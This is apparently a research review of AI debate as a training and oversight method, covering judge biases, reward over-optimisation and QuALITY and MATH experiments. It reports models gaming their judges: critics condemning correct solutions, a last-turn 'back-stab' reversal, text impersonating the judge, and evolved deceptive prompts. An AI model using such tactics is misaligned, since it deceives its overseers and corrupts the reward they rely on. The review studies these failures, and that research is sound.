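Best-of-n selection has no weight updates, which makes the effect of a bias easier to calculate. Rank a pool of N answers by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. Draw n answers at random, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the highest rank. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, use this procedure in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). The probability of selecting the answer ranked k is

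$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that every draw has rank k or lower. Subtracting the probability that every draw ranks below k leaves the probability that the best draw has rank k. In a pool of 50, the top answer has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. With ten draws, the winner comes from the bottom half of the pool about once in a thousand times.

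An invented pool of ten answers is made up of five pairs. The two answers in each pair are equally good, but one is plain and the other emphatic. The judge ranks better pairs above worse ones, and its slight bias towards emphatic answers only breaks ties. The emphatic answers therefore have ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the chance that the winner is emphatic is the sum of P(k) over those ranks.

| Draws (n) | Winner is emphatic | Winner is from the best pair |
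|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% |
| 5 | 62% | 67% |
| 10 | 74% | 89% |
| 20 | 89% | 99% |

Although the bias in this example never ranks a worse answer above a better one, it makes nearly nine in ten winners emphatic. A bias this slight would need more draws to have the same effect in a larger pool with finer differences in quality. Selection also improves quality here, and the emphatic style is a by-product. A stronger bias would rank emphatic wrong answers above plain correct ones, and more selection would then lower accuracy. This happened on programming problems when Arcadia Alignment selected solutions against the judge alone.

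### Over-optimised rewards

The historical source on this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

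For best-of-n, they described the gold score with the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's original ones. α describes the early gain and β the damage from moving too far, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for 10 draws and 2.4 for 1,000.

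The simplest explanation of over-optimisation treats the proxy score as true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, the expected share of each extra point of score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of each extra point reflects real quality. This share is always positive, so noise of this kind can slow improvement but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, it may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy, so over-optimisation doesn't require a debater capable of deliberately manipulating the judge.

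More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the useful gain depends on the proxy's training data. They found that it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has little left to gain and risks making the answers worse. The logarithm makes this limit expensive to raise. Doubling it would take roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons.

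Neither result transfers directly to debate, where the judge is usually a general-purpose model following a prompt, not a reward model trained on a known set of comparisons. The initial rise isn't guaranteed, since Wang found no clear improvement at any stage of training. But Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which gives some support for using best-of-n as a substitute for training that takes less compute.

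### Which biases a debater can use

A debater can exploit a bias only if something it writes affects the feature that the judge favours.

A debater has complete control over the length and tone of its arguments, and can use both on almost any question. Stronger judges leave less to exploit. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), adding a fixed piece of harmless padding produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 in Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 in models from MiniMax. Even the smaller bias could matter in training, because the same small advantage recurs on question after question.

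Human judges also respond to style in debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as padding or needless jargon. Averaged over four such styles, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the style, whether or not that side was right. The estimated effect of each style was positive, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it had shifted at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side, so randomly chosen padding would probably have less effect.

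If the program shuffles the order in which the judge reads the two sides, a debater can't benefit from a judge's preference for the side it reads first or second. Shuffling works only when both debaters write at the same time, because a reply would make no sense if the judge read it before the argument it answers.

When debaters speak in a fixed order, language-model judges tend to favour the last speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge debates on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. When the debaters took turns, the second one won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 also favoured the side that concluded the debate, and in *Debatrix* (2024),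 GPT-4 usually picked the team that spoke last. *Debatrix* suggests that the last speaker seems more convincing because it can refute the others without being refuted.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having both debaters write at the same time and then swapping their arguments. This doesn't work in a proposer-critic debate, because the critic needs a solution to criticise.

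A fixed advantage for the last speaker doesn't by itself change how a critic argues, because training responds only to differences in how critiques score, and every critique gets the same bonus for coming last. But the critic can learn to exploit speaking last by making claims that the proposer could refute if allowed to reply. Critics have learned to turn judges against correct solutions this way.

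A judge's preference for its own style favours neither side in self-play. But when the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, nothing offsets that preference, and a model can gain by writing more like the judge. Wang may have seen this happen when models trained against a Llama judge stopped marking their final answers with the symbols they had learned earlier and began writing "The answer is:", a common phrase in Llama's own solutions. He didn't test whether the phrase itself made the judge more likely to accept an answer.

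### When a bias cancels

A simple score makes it clear when two debaters' habits offset each other. Suppose debaters A and B defend different answers, and the judge's score for A is

$$s = t + b\,(L_A - L_B)$$

The truth term t is positive if A is right and negative if B is right. L is the length of each debater's argument, and b is the strength of the judge's length bias. The judge picks A with probability

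$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

so a score of zero means even odds. Liu and colleagues analysed their data with a similar model, in which a style adds a fixed amount to the score of whichever side uses it.

As an invented example, let t be 1 when A is right and −1 when B is right, and let b be 0.5 for every 100 words that A writes more than B. Suppose A is right. If both debaters write 100 words, the judge picks A 73% of the time. If B learns to write 300 words and A doesn't, the score falls to zero and the judge picks A half the time. Once A also writes 300 words, the two length terms cancel and the judge again picks A 73% of the time.

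The verdicts are now as accurate as before because the effects of the debaters' extra length cancel out. But each debater still has an incentive to write more, and would be at a disadvantage if it alone went back to 100 words. The win rate in self-play may not show the shift to longer arguments either.

The effect cancels out only if both debaters pick up the habit to the same degree, the extra words don't distract the judge from the truth term, and the habit helps both sides equally. Padding may do so, but invented evidence probably helps the wrong side more, since the side that is right usually has real evidence to offer. Liu and colleagues gave only one side the manipulative style in each debate, so their experiment doesn't test whether the effect disappears when both sides use it.

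In a proposer-critic debate, the two texts do different jobs and nothing makes their lengths match. The judge's score for accepting the solution is

$$s = t + b\,(L_P - L_C)$$

where P is the proposer and C the critic, and t is positive if the solution is correct and negative if it is wrong. With the same invented numbers and equal lengths, the judge accepts 73% of correct solutions and 27% of wrong ones. If the critic learns to write 400 words more than the proposer, these figures fall to 27% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, and being right is worth 22 points to the proposer instead of 46. Even equal lengths might not restore the balance, because a judge may respond differently to a long solution and a long critique, and each would then need its own value of b.

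In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question. The researchers responded by limiting the length of critiques but not of the proposer's original solutions.

They also tried a more symmetrical setup without a critic. The judge read two solutions to the same problem, both written by the model in training, and picked the better one. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make it harder for a wrong one to convince the judge. But the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, even when the number of verdicts was the same. The experiment was preliminary, and the solutions didn't respond to each other as debaters' arguments do. Still, the result is evidence that comparing two outputs of the same model doesn't remove the incentive to exploit a bias.

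### Why the habit spreads across questions

A trick is harmful mainly when a model learns it on some questions and uses it on all of them. Kenton and colleagues report evidence of this in an appendix on smaller datasets. They repeated two of their training runs on a random 20% of the original questions. One run used a judge and no critic, and the other used the answer key. They then measured how well the model's reward on its training questions carried over to questions it had not trained on.

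With fewer training questions, the reward on those questions rose faster in both runs. Much less of that improvement carried over to new questions than before in the run with the answer key, but only slightly less did in the run with the judge. The researchers conclude that learning to convince a judge is "an easier generalisation problem" than learning to solve the mathematics correctly.

Their explanation is that a judge's exploitable errors are probably similar from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A method for counting combinations is useless on most geometry problems, but a confident tone can go into any solution. So can text that impersonates the judge, which the model came to insert in nearly every solution in their main run without a critic. If this explanation is right, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model a habit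 that affects its answers to all the others.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers offer it as an intuition, and say they don't understand what causes the same pattern in their full-size runs. Alternatively, the model may have memorised some of the answers to its training questions. This would raise the reward from an answer key without helping on new questions, and might do less to convince a judge that reads the whole solution. The result also comes from training without a critic, so we can't tell from it whether a habit learned in debate would spread as easily.

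Best-of-n can't show which habits a debater would learn in training, because it selects the answer to each question separately and carries nothing over to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that reinforcement learning may select for "universal judge-hacking" habits that its method would miss. So a debate format that looks safe under best-of-n could still teach a model to exploit the judge during training.

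## Debaters trained where claims can be checked against quotations

The best evidence that training debaters to win can improve their arguments comes from studies of debates about short stories, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The judge can't read the story, but a program checks whether the debaters' quotations appear in it. In two of the three main studies, the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

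### Hidden stories and checked quotations

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. A question counts as hard if fewer than half of five people answered it correctly when given 45 seconds each to skim the text. Each debate uses two of a question's answers. The story is hidden from the judge, so the judge knows less about it than the debaters do, even if it is an equally capable model.

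Arnesen and colleagues write that debates between people on these questions had mixed results. They did not help in two experiments where the judge could see the story briefly. They did help in a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, who hid the story completely and let the judge ask questions. In that same experiment, debates between GPT-4 models did not help.

The quotation check only compares text, so it can catch an invented passage but not a misleading one. Arnesen and colleagues include a debate about why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater argues that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having "all the babies we want". The other argues that they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. A program can check whether both quotations appear in the story, but the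 judge has to decide which one answers the question.

### Self-play at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 on 1,586 of these questions and tested them on another 500. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with what the other side wrote. The model argued both sides of every question. The judge scored each answer, and the reward for an argument was its own answer's score minus the other answer's score.

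Training made the debaters more persuasive. Versions from later in training had higher Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses as in chess, and best-of-n selection raised the ratings further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought the model was learning to find better evidence. The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant.

Radhakrishnan then used the answer key to train a judge alongside the debaters. For comparison, a second, "blind" judge learned from the same questions but never saw any arguments.

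| Training steps | Judge accuracy | Blind judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure averages over the whole pool of weaker and stronger debaters, so the 4.6-point gain is evidence about training judges rather than debaters. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the judge's accuracy and the debaters' ratings. Accuracy did depend heavily on which side had the stronger debater, though less so for the trained judge.

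The experiment showed that self-play produces more persuasive debaters, but it did not establish whether more persuasive debaters help a judge find the truth. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak for this hoped-for benefit to appear.

### Selecting persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues found the relationship that Radhakrishnan had looked for, and they didn't train the debaters in their main experiments. Instead, they had each model write up to 32 versions of an argument and kept the one that GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, rated as most persuasive. Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to criticism. These methods produced 20 debaters of different strengths, built on four language models.

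Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. The pattern also held for judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, the model that had selected the arguments.

In debates between the strongest debaters, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time. It scored 48%, about chance, when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 92.5% when it could read the story. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 60% without help.

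In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which developers had already trained to be helpful and honest, argued well for correct answers from the start and badly for wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the wrong arguments. Debate used the same kind of models, so having an opponent seems to explain the different result, although the judge may also have benefited simply from reading evidence for both answers.

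A further test suggests that the quotations mattered more than the reasoning around them. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater defending the wrong answer. The researchers still kept both in their main experiments, because people find such debates more natural to read.

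The best debaters also relied more on genuine quotations. When human judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, the most common cause was a weak case for the correct one, usually because the debater had picked poor passages.

### Beyond reading comprehension

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether these results depend on hidden texts. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, including QuALITY, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater in the main comparison, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

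Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but consultancy is probably an easy baseline. A judge that answers the question alone is a harder one.

On the three tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the text helped even more. On the five text-only tasks with no hidden text, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone. The result for Gemini 1.5 Pro is weak evidence about supervising stronger models, since the debaters were also Gemini 1.5 Pro.

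The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Judges were more accurate with stronger debaters on the tasks with a hidden text, but on the other tasks the debaters' ratings were close together and accuracy barely changed. Choosing the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because choosing the best of several arguments is meant to imitate training.

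They also read 12 debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case but still lost. Comparing texts can't help here, because the dispute is over whether one step of the reasoning follows from another.

### Training a small model to debate

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, modified to read a whole story at once. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, about a fifth of them written by people and the rest by Khan and colleagues' strongest debater.

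The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts on 851 debates and 760 consultancies. The original model was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and brought its stated confidence closer to how often it was right. They did not train the judge any further after that.

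Each debate had two rounds, and the two sides wrote at the same time. To collect training data, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They picked one side as the target. The target wrote two versions of its opening speech, and the opponent wrote one.
2. Each version continued as a separate debate, in which the target again wrote two versions of its second speech. This produced four complete debates.
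3. The judge read all four and gave its confidence in the target's answer each time.
4. A second speech received the confidence from its own debate. An opening speech received the average from the two debates that contained it.

The result is three pairs of speeches, each pair for the same side at the same point in a debate. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard training method, takes such pairs and makes the better speech more likely relative to the worse one. It normally uses only the information about which speech was better, so a speech that earned 61% confidence counts as a full winner over one that earned 60%. Arnesen and colleagues instead turned the difference in confidence into a target probability,

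$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (C_0 - C_1)}}$$

where C₀ and C₁ are the judge's confidence after each speech and γ, which they set to 7 for debate, controls how much a difference counts. For confidences of 61% and 60%, the target is 52%, so the pair has little effect. For 80% and 60%, it is also 80%. Training then adjusts the model until the preference implied by its own probabilities is close to P. That implied preference is

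$$P_\theta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (g_0 - g_1)}}$$

where g is the logarithm of how many times more likely a speech has become since the start of this stage, and β, here 0.5, limits how far the model moves. The researchers also added a small term that directly raises the probability of the better speech. This version produced more persuasive debaters than ordinary DPO. They ran it twice, collecting 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions each time, and the answer key played no part in the reward.

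In tests on 433 other questions, the trained debater beat the model it had started from in 82.5% of debates. When each version argued against itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater than with the original, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing. The judge accepted the original consultant's answer 36% of the time and the trained one's about 50% of the time, but the judge became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

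Half of the consultants' answers were correct, so an acceptance rate of 50% isn't in itself a sign of exploitation. The judge may have accepted the original consultant's answers too rarely. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that it was used to transcripts by people and GPT-4-Turbo, and marked down the small model's writing because it was weaker or less familiar.

### What the debaters and consultants learned

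Trained debaters used 96% more quoted words than the original model. Trained consultants used 70% fewer, though the consultants varied so much that this drop was barely significant. They also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in the trained consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. The prompt had asked for new material there, so rewards again seem to have outweighed instructions.

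To check whether the models had merely learned what one judge favored, the researchers had a second judge, GPT-4o, decide the same contests. They hadn't fine-tuned GPT-4o or used it in training. Across versions of the model from different points in training, the correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

Arnesen and colleagues conclude that debaters may be learning generally useful ways to argue, while consultants learn whatever happens to persuade their own judge. They attribute the difference to the debater's opponent, whose presence makes low-effort tactics less effective. An unsupported assertion can look convincing by itself, but less so beside a speech that quotes the story.

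They tested this explanation with two stronger forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers combine the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, as in a debate, but neither consultant sees the other's speeches. The table shows accuracy averaged over the versions of each model. "Easy" questions are the 66% on which the original debater would have chosen the correct answer itself.

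| Format | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy comes from showing the judge a case for both answers. Double consultancy also does this, and debate beats it by only about 2 points, with nearly all of the difference on hard questions.

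The clearest evidence that training with an opponent helps comes from a single-round experiment. Because neither side could reply, the judge saw the same format in debate and in double consultancy, and only the models' training differed. The judge was equally accurate in both at the start, but during the second half of training it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. The extra accuracy can't come just from seeing both sides, because the judge saw one speech from each side in both formats.

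### Did the debaters learn to inform the judge?

The 4-point gain is good evidence that the debaters learned something useful. If they had learned only tricks that work equally well for true and false answers, the judge's accuracy should not have risen. But they could have become better at both finding evidence and exploiting the judge, and accuracy would still have risen, because habits shared by both debaters can cancel out in self-play.

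The comparison with GPT-4o was meant to detect such exploitation, but it can only detect tricks that work on one judge and fail on the other. Both judges are OpenAI models from the same period and may well share biases. For example, if both tend to trust anything that looks like a citation, both would favour a debater that quotes more, even if the quotations are irrelevant. A judge from another developer would have been a stricter test, but would still miss biases common to most language models. The correlation is also between win rates, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's verdicts became more accurate.

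The low correlation for consultants may have other causes too. Their acceptance rate rose by only 14 points during training, while the debaters' win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%. When values lie close together, random variation has a larger effect and usually lowers the correlation. GPT-4o may also have been inclined to agree with any consultant, as GPT-4-Turbo was before fine-tuning, which would have hidden differences between them. The increase in repetition still suggests that the consultants learned something worse than the debaters did, but the correlations of 0.51 and 0.98 probably exaggerate the difference.

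Rebuttal seems to have contributed very little. The judge was just as accurate after one round as after two, although only the second round let debaters answer each other. Khan and colleagues also found that extra rounds didn't make debate more accurate, as did Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems and found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and that a single critique gave most of the benefit. Arcadia Alignment did see higher accuracy with a rebuttal round, but on only ten programming questions.

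The original argument for debate was that an opponent would expose a lie. In the QuALITY experiments, a program exposes invented quotations, the most blatant kind of lie, and the judge mostly weighs the two debaters' evidence. The experiments therefore barely test whether an opponent could expose invented quotations without the program.

The debater was also far less capable than its judge, apart from having access to the story. Debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the debaters, and an 8-billion-parameter debater may have been too weak to find tricks that a larger one would discover. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might confuse the judge with long, tangled arguments. The judge was also trained on human verdicts from the same kind of debate, so the result may not hold for a judge that is only given a prompt.

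The training was also short. Accuracy rose with further training, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign, but it could still fall later. Gao and colleagues showed that this can happen when a reward is over-optimised.

A newer experiment on QuALITY gives a little evidence of what longer optimisation might do. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left the model unchanged and evolved its prompts. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters using the prompts competed, and a language model wrote new variants of the winning prompts.

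In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, prompts with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (a correlation of 0.892). That run used only ten questions, and the comparison included a family of deliberately bad prompts, which probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, with 100 questions, the rational prompts led for most of the run, but the deceptive ones, which had evolved from instructions such as "You invent data", overtook them in the last two generations. Two generations are too few to establish a trend, and a higher rating for deception doesn't prove that accuracy fell. Reedi and colleagues nevertheless advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

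The most important limit on all these results is that they depend on checkable evidence. Khan and colleagues say their findings apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which its answer is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that verification contributed more to accuracy on QuALITY than argument did, and doubt that people supervising more capable AI systems would have a way to verify claims like this. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on these questions shrinks when the judge can read the text, which suggests some of the benefit comes from finding passages rather than checking claims.

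Debaters who can use quotations can become more persuasive honestly by finding better passages, and the side with the correct answer usually has more of them to find. Training can then reward the search for evidence more than style. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics problems. The judge could read the whole solution, but no program marked a critic's false objection as unverified.

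## Critics that learn to condemn correct answers

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with no program to check the critic's claims. The proposer's answers improved, but the critic learned to make the judge reject correct ones.

### Four ways to train one model

The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, played both proposer and critic. The researchers used two frozen judges: Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, and Qwen3-30B-A3B itself. With each judge, they compared four kinds of training:

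- **Two-turn debate.** The proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge decides.
- **Four-turn debate.** The proposer also replies to the critique, and the critic answers that reply before the judge decides.
- **Consultancy.** The proposer writes a solution and the judge decides without a critic. The model chooses its own answer, so this matches the RLAIF baseline of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues and not the consultancies with assigned answers.
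- **RLVR.** The reward comes from the answer key.

Both debaters reasoned in private before their first turn. The researchers limited each piece of text, including the private reasoning, to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words.

Each training step used 64 questions and ran eight debates on each. The algorithm compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight proposers on the same question, and did the same separately for the critics. A solution therefore had to do better than other attempts at the same problem, however low the average was.

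Wells and colleagues expected RLVR to give the highest accuracy and consultancy the lowest, with debate in between. They thought a consultant might even find tricks resembling jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its instructions.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy on new questions rose in every run. The four methods ranked in the expected order with the Llama judge but differed little with the Qwen judge, probably because the Qwen judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. Its verdicts were therefore nearly as good a reward as the answer key, which left little for a critic to add.

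In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. The critic could exploit even a judge that was as capable as the critic and almost always right before training.

Some of the fall in judge accuracy would have happened anyway, because a judge that rejects most solutions is wrong more often as the proposer improves. But the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected doesn't depend on how many solutions are correct, and it rose in both four-turn runs.

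These errors are the opposite of those in Wang's experiment, where there was no critic and the judges came to accept more wrong answers.

### Blanket condemnation and the last-turn reversal

Wells and colleagues read transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. A typical critique repeated that the solution was incomplete and "not sufficient as a proof". The researchers call this the spurious-critique strategy.

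That complaint is useful to a critic because it fits almost any solution. MATH problems ask for a final answer, and a solution can reach the right one without proving every step. The critic can make the complaint without identifying an error, so the proposer can't easily refute it.

In four-turn debates, the critic also learned to approve the solution first and condemn it later. It wrote that "the proposal appears correct" in its opening critique, then called the same solution "INCORRECT" in its final turn. Wells and colleagues call this the back-stab strategy. It probably works because the approval gives the proposer nothing to rebut, and the attack comes after the proposer's last turn. Each critic received one reward for the whole debate, so a successful attack at the end would also have reinforced the approval at the beginning.

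A careful judge would have penalised the critic for the contradiction. Instead, the strong language seemed to sway the Llama judge, although confident wording rarely misled the stronger judges tested on TruthfulQA. The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues also learned to nitpick and bluff, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model or dataset.

### The critic's incentives

Wells and colleagues think the critic learns to condemn correct answers because of two features of the game. The critic earns more only when the judge rejects the solution, and nothing rewards it for being honest. It also speaks last, and language-model judges tend to favour the last speaker. The researchers expect similar behaviour from other models and on other questions.

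They also distinguish between choices that set the starting point of training, such as the prompts, and choices that steer it, such as the order of turns and the reward rule. They suspect that the effects of the starting point may fade in long training runs. If so, telling the critic to be fair would at most delay the problem. This is consistent with the "Honest Broker" critics, which ended up attacking correct solutions despite their instructions.

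The diagnosis is plausible, but Wells and colleagues haven't tested it by changing the critic's reward or the speaking order. The critic also speaks last in two-turn debates, but the sharp fall they describe is in a four-turn run, so giving the critic a second turn may matter as much as letting it speak last.

### Possible repairs

One suggested repair is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. But it is hard to decide when the proposer is right. If the judge decides, the proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious, and a judge that accepted the critic's false claims may accept the proposer's too.

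*RLAC* (2025), a method for training models on free-form tasks, avoids rewarding critics for condemning correct answers by having an external validator check their objections. The critic picks a requirement that the output may fail to meet, and the validator determines whether the output meets it. The result is used to train both the generator and the critic, so the critic isn't rewarded for a baseless objection. This works well for a program that can be run on a test case, but debate is meant largely for questions where no such validator exists.

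Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the truth would address the incentive more directly, but it requires an answer key. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed proposer, and the critic learned only slowly to bring the judge to the correct verdict. When they rewarded the same model for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could therefore recognise many of the errors, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

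Wells and colleagues also suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, much as Carro and colleagues did throughout their debates. The critic then couldn't tailor its last attack to the proposer's last defence. But this wouldn't prevent the last-turn reversal, because the proposer still couldn't answer an attack it hadn't seen. To prevent that, the judge would also have to disregard new objections in the final statements.

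Clearer instructions for the judge might also help. The researchers weren't sure they had defined its three possible verdicts well. If the judge treated "incomplete" as a reason to reject an answer, then the critic's most common complaint, that answers were incomplete, was partly a response to the instructions.

Another option is for both debaters to propose solutions and argue over which is better. When Wells and colleagues tried this, the debaters often gave essentially the same solution and then agreed or argued about trivial details. The researchers don't know whether repairs like these would produce a reliable design or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

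### How a proposer learns from a judge that mostly rejects

A proposer can keep improving under a harsh judge as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. This invented example, with eight solutions to one problem, four of them correct, shows why.

| | Before the critic learns | After the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 30% | 2% |
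| Difference | 60 points | 18 points |
| Average reward of the eight solutions | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Correct solution, compared with the average | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Wrong solution, compared with the average | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Judge accuracy if 80% of all solutions are correct | 86% | 36% |

In the last column, the judge is wrong more often than right, but correct solutions still earn more than average and wrong ones earn less, so the update favours correct solutions.

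*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this mathematically for training with an unreliable verifier, a judge or program that marks answers right or wrong. In its model, the direction of learning depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, training drives out wrong answers. If J is zero, training has no tendency either way, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point about debate: judge accuracy doesn't have to rise for proposer accuracy to rise, provided that the verdicts are informative on average.

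The proposer does learn more slowly. In the example, the advantage of a correct solution shrinks by 70%. If the judge gives each solution a single yes-or-no verdict, it also rejects all eight solutions 38% of the time, and the proposer then learns nothing from that question. Before the critic learned to condemn correct answers, all eight verdicts would have been the same less than 1% of the time.

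Experiments with artificial errors suggest that rejecting correct answers can do little harm to training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on tasks scored by unit tests (small programs that check other programs) and reversed some of the results at random. With 5% of wrong answers accepted, the best score was 0.892 when 5% of correct answers were rejected and 0.896 when 50% were. The best score was 0.781 when half of the correct answers were rejected and half of the wrong ones accepted, which makes the reward unrelated to correctness. All runs used the same random seed, so small differences between scores mean little.

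*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. A trained critic's false rejections aren't random, because the critic can learn to trigger them, but the proposer has no reason to do so. If the critic's attacks work equally well on all correct solutions, they should affect the proposer much as random rejections do. If they work better on brief solutions, which are easier to call incomplete, the proposer may learn to write longer ones even if they are no more accurate.

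### Limits of the evidence

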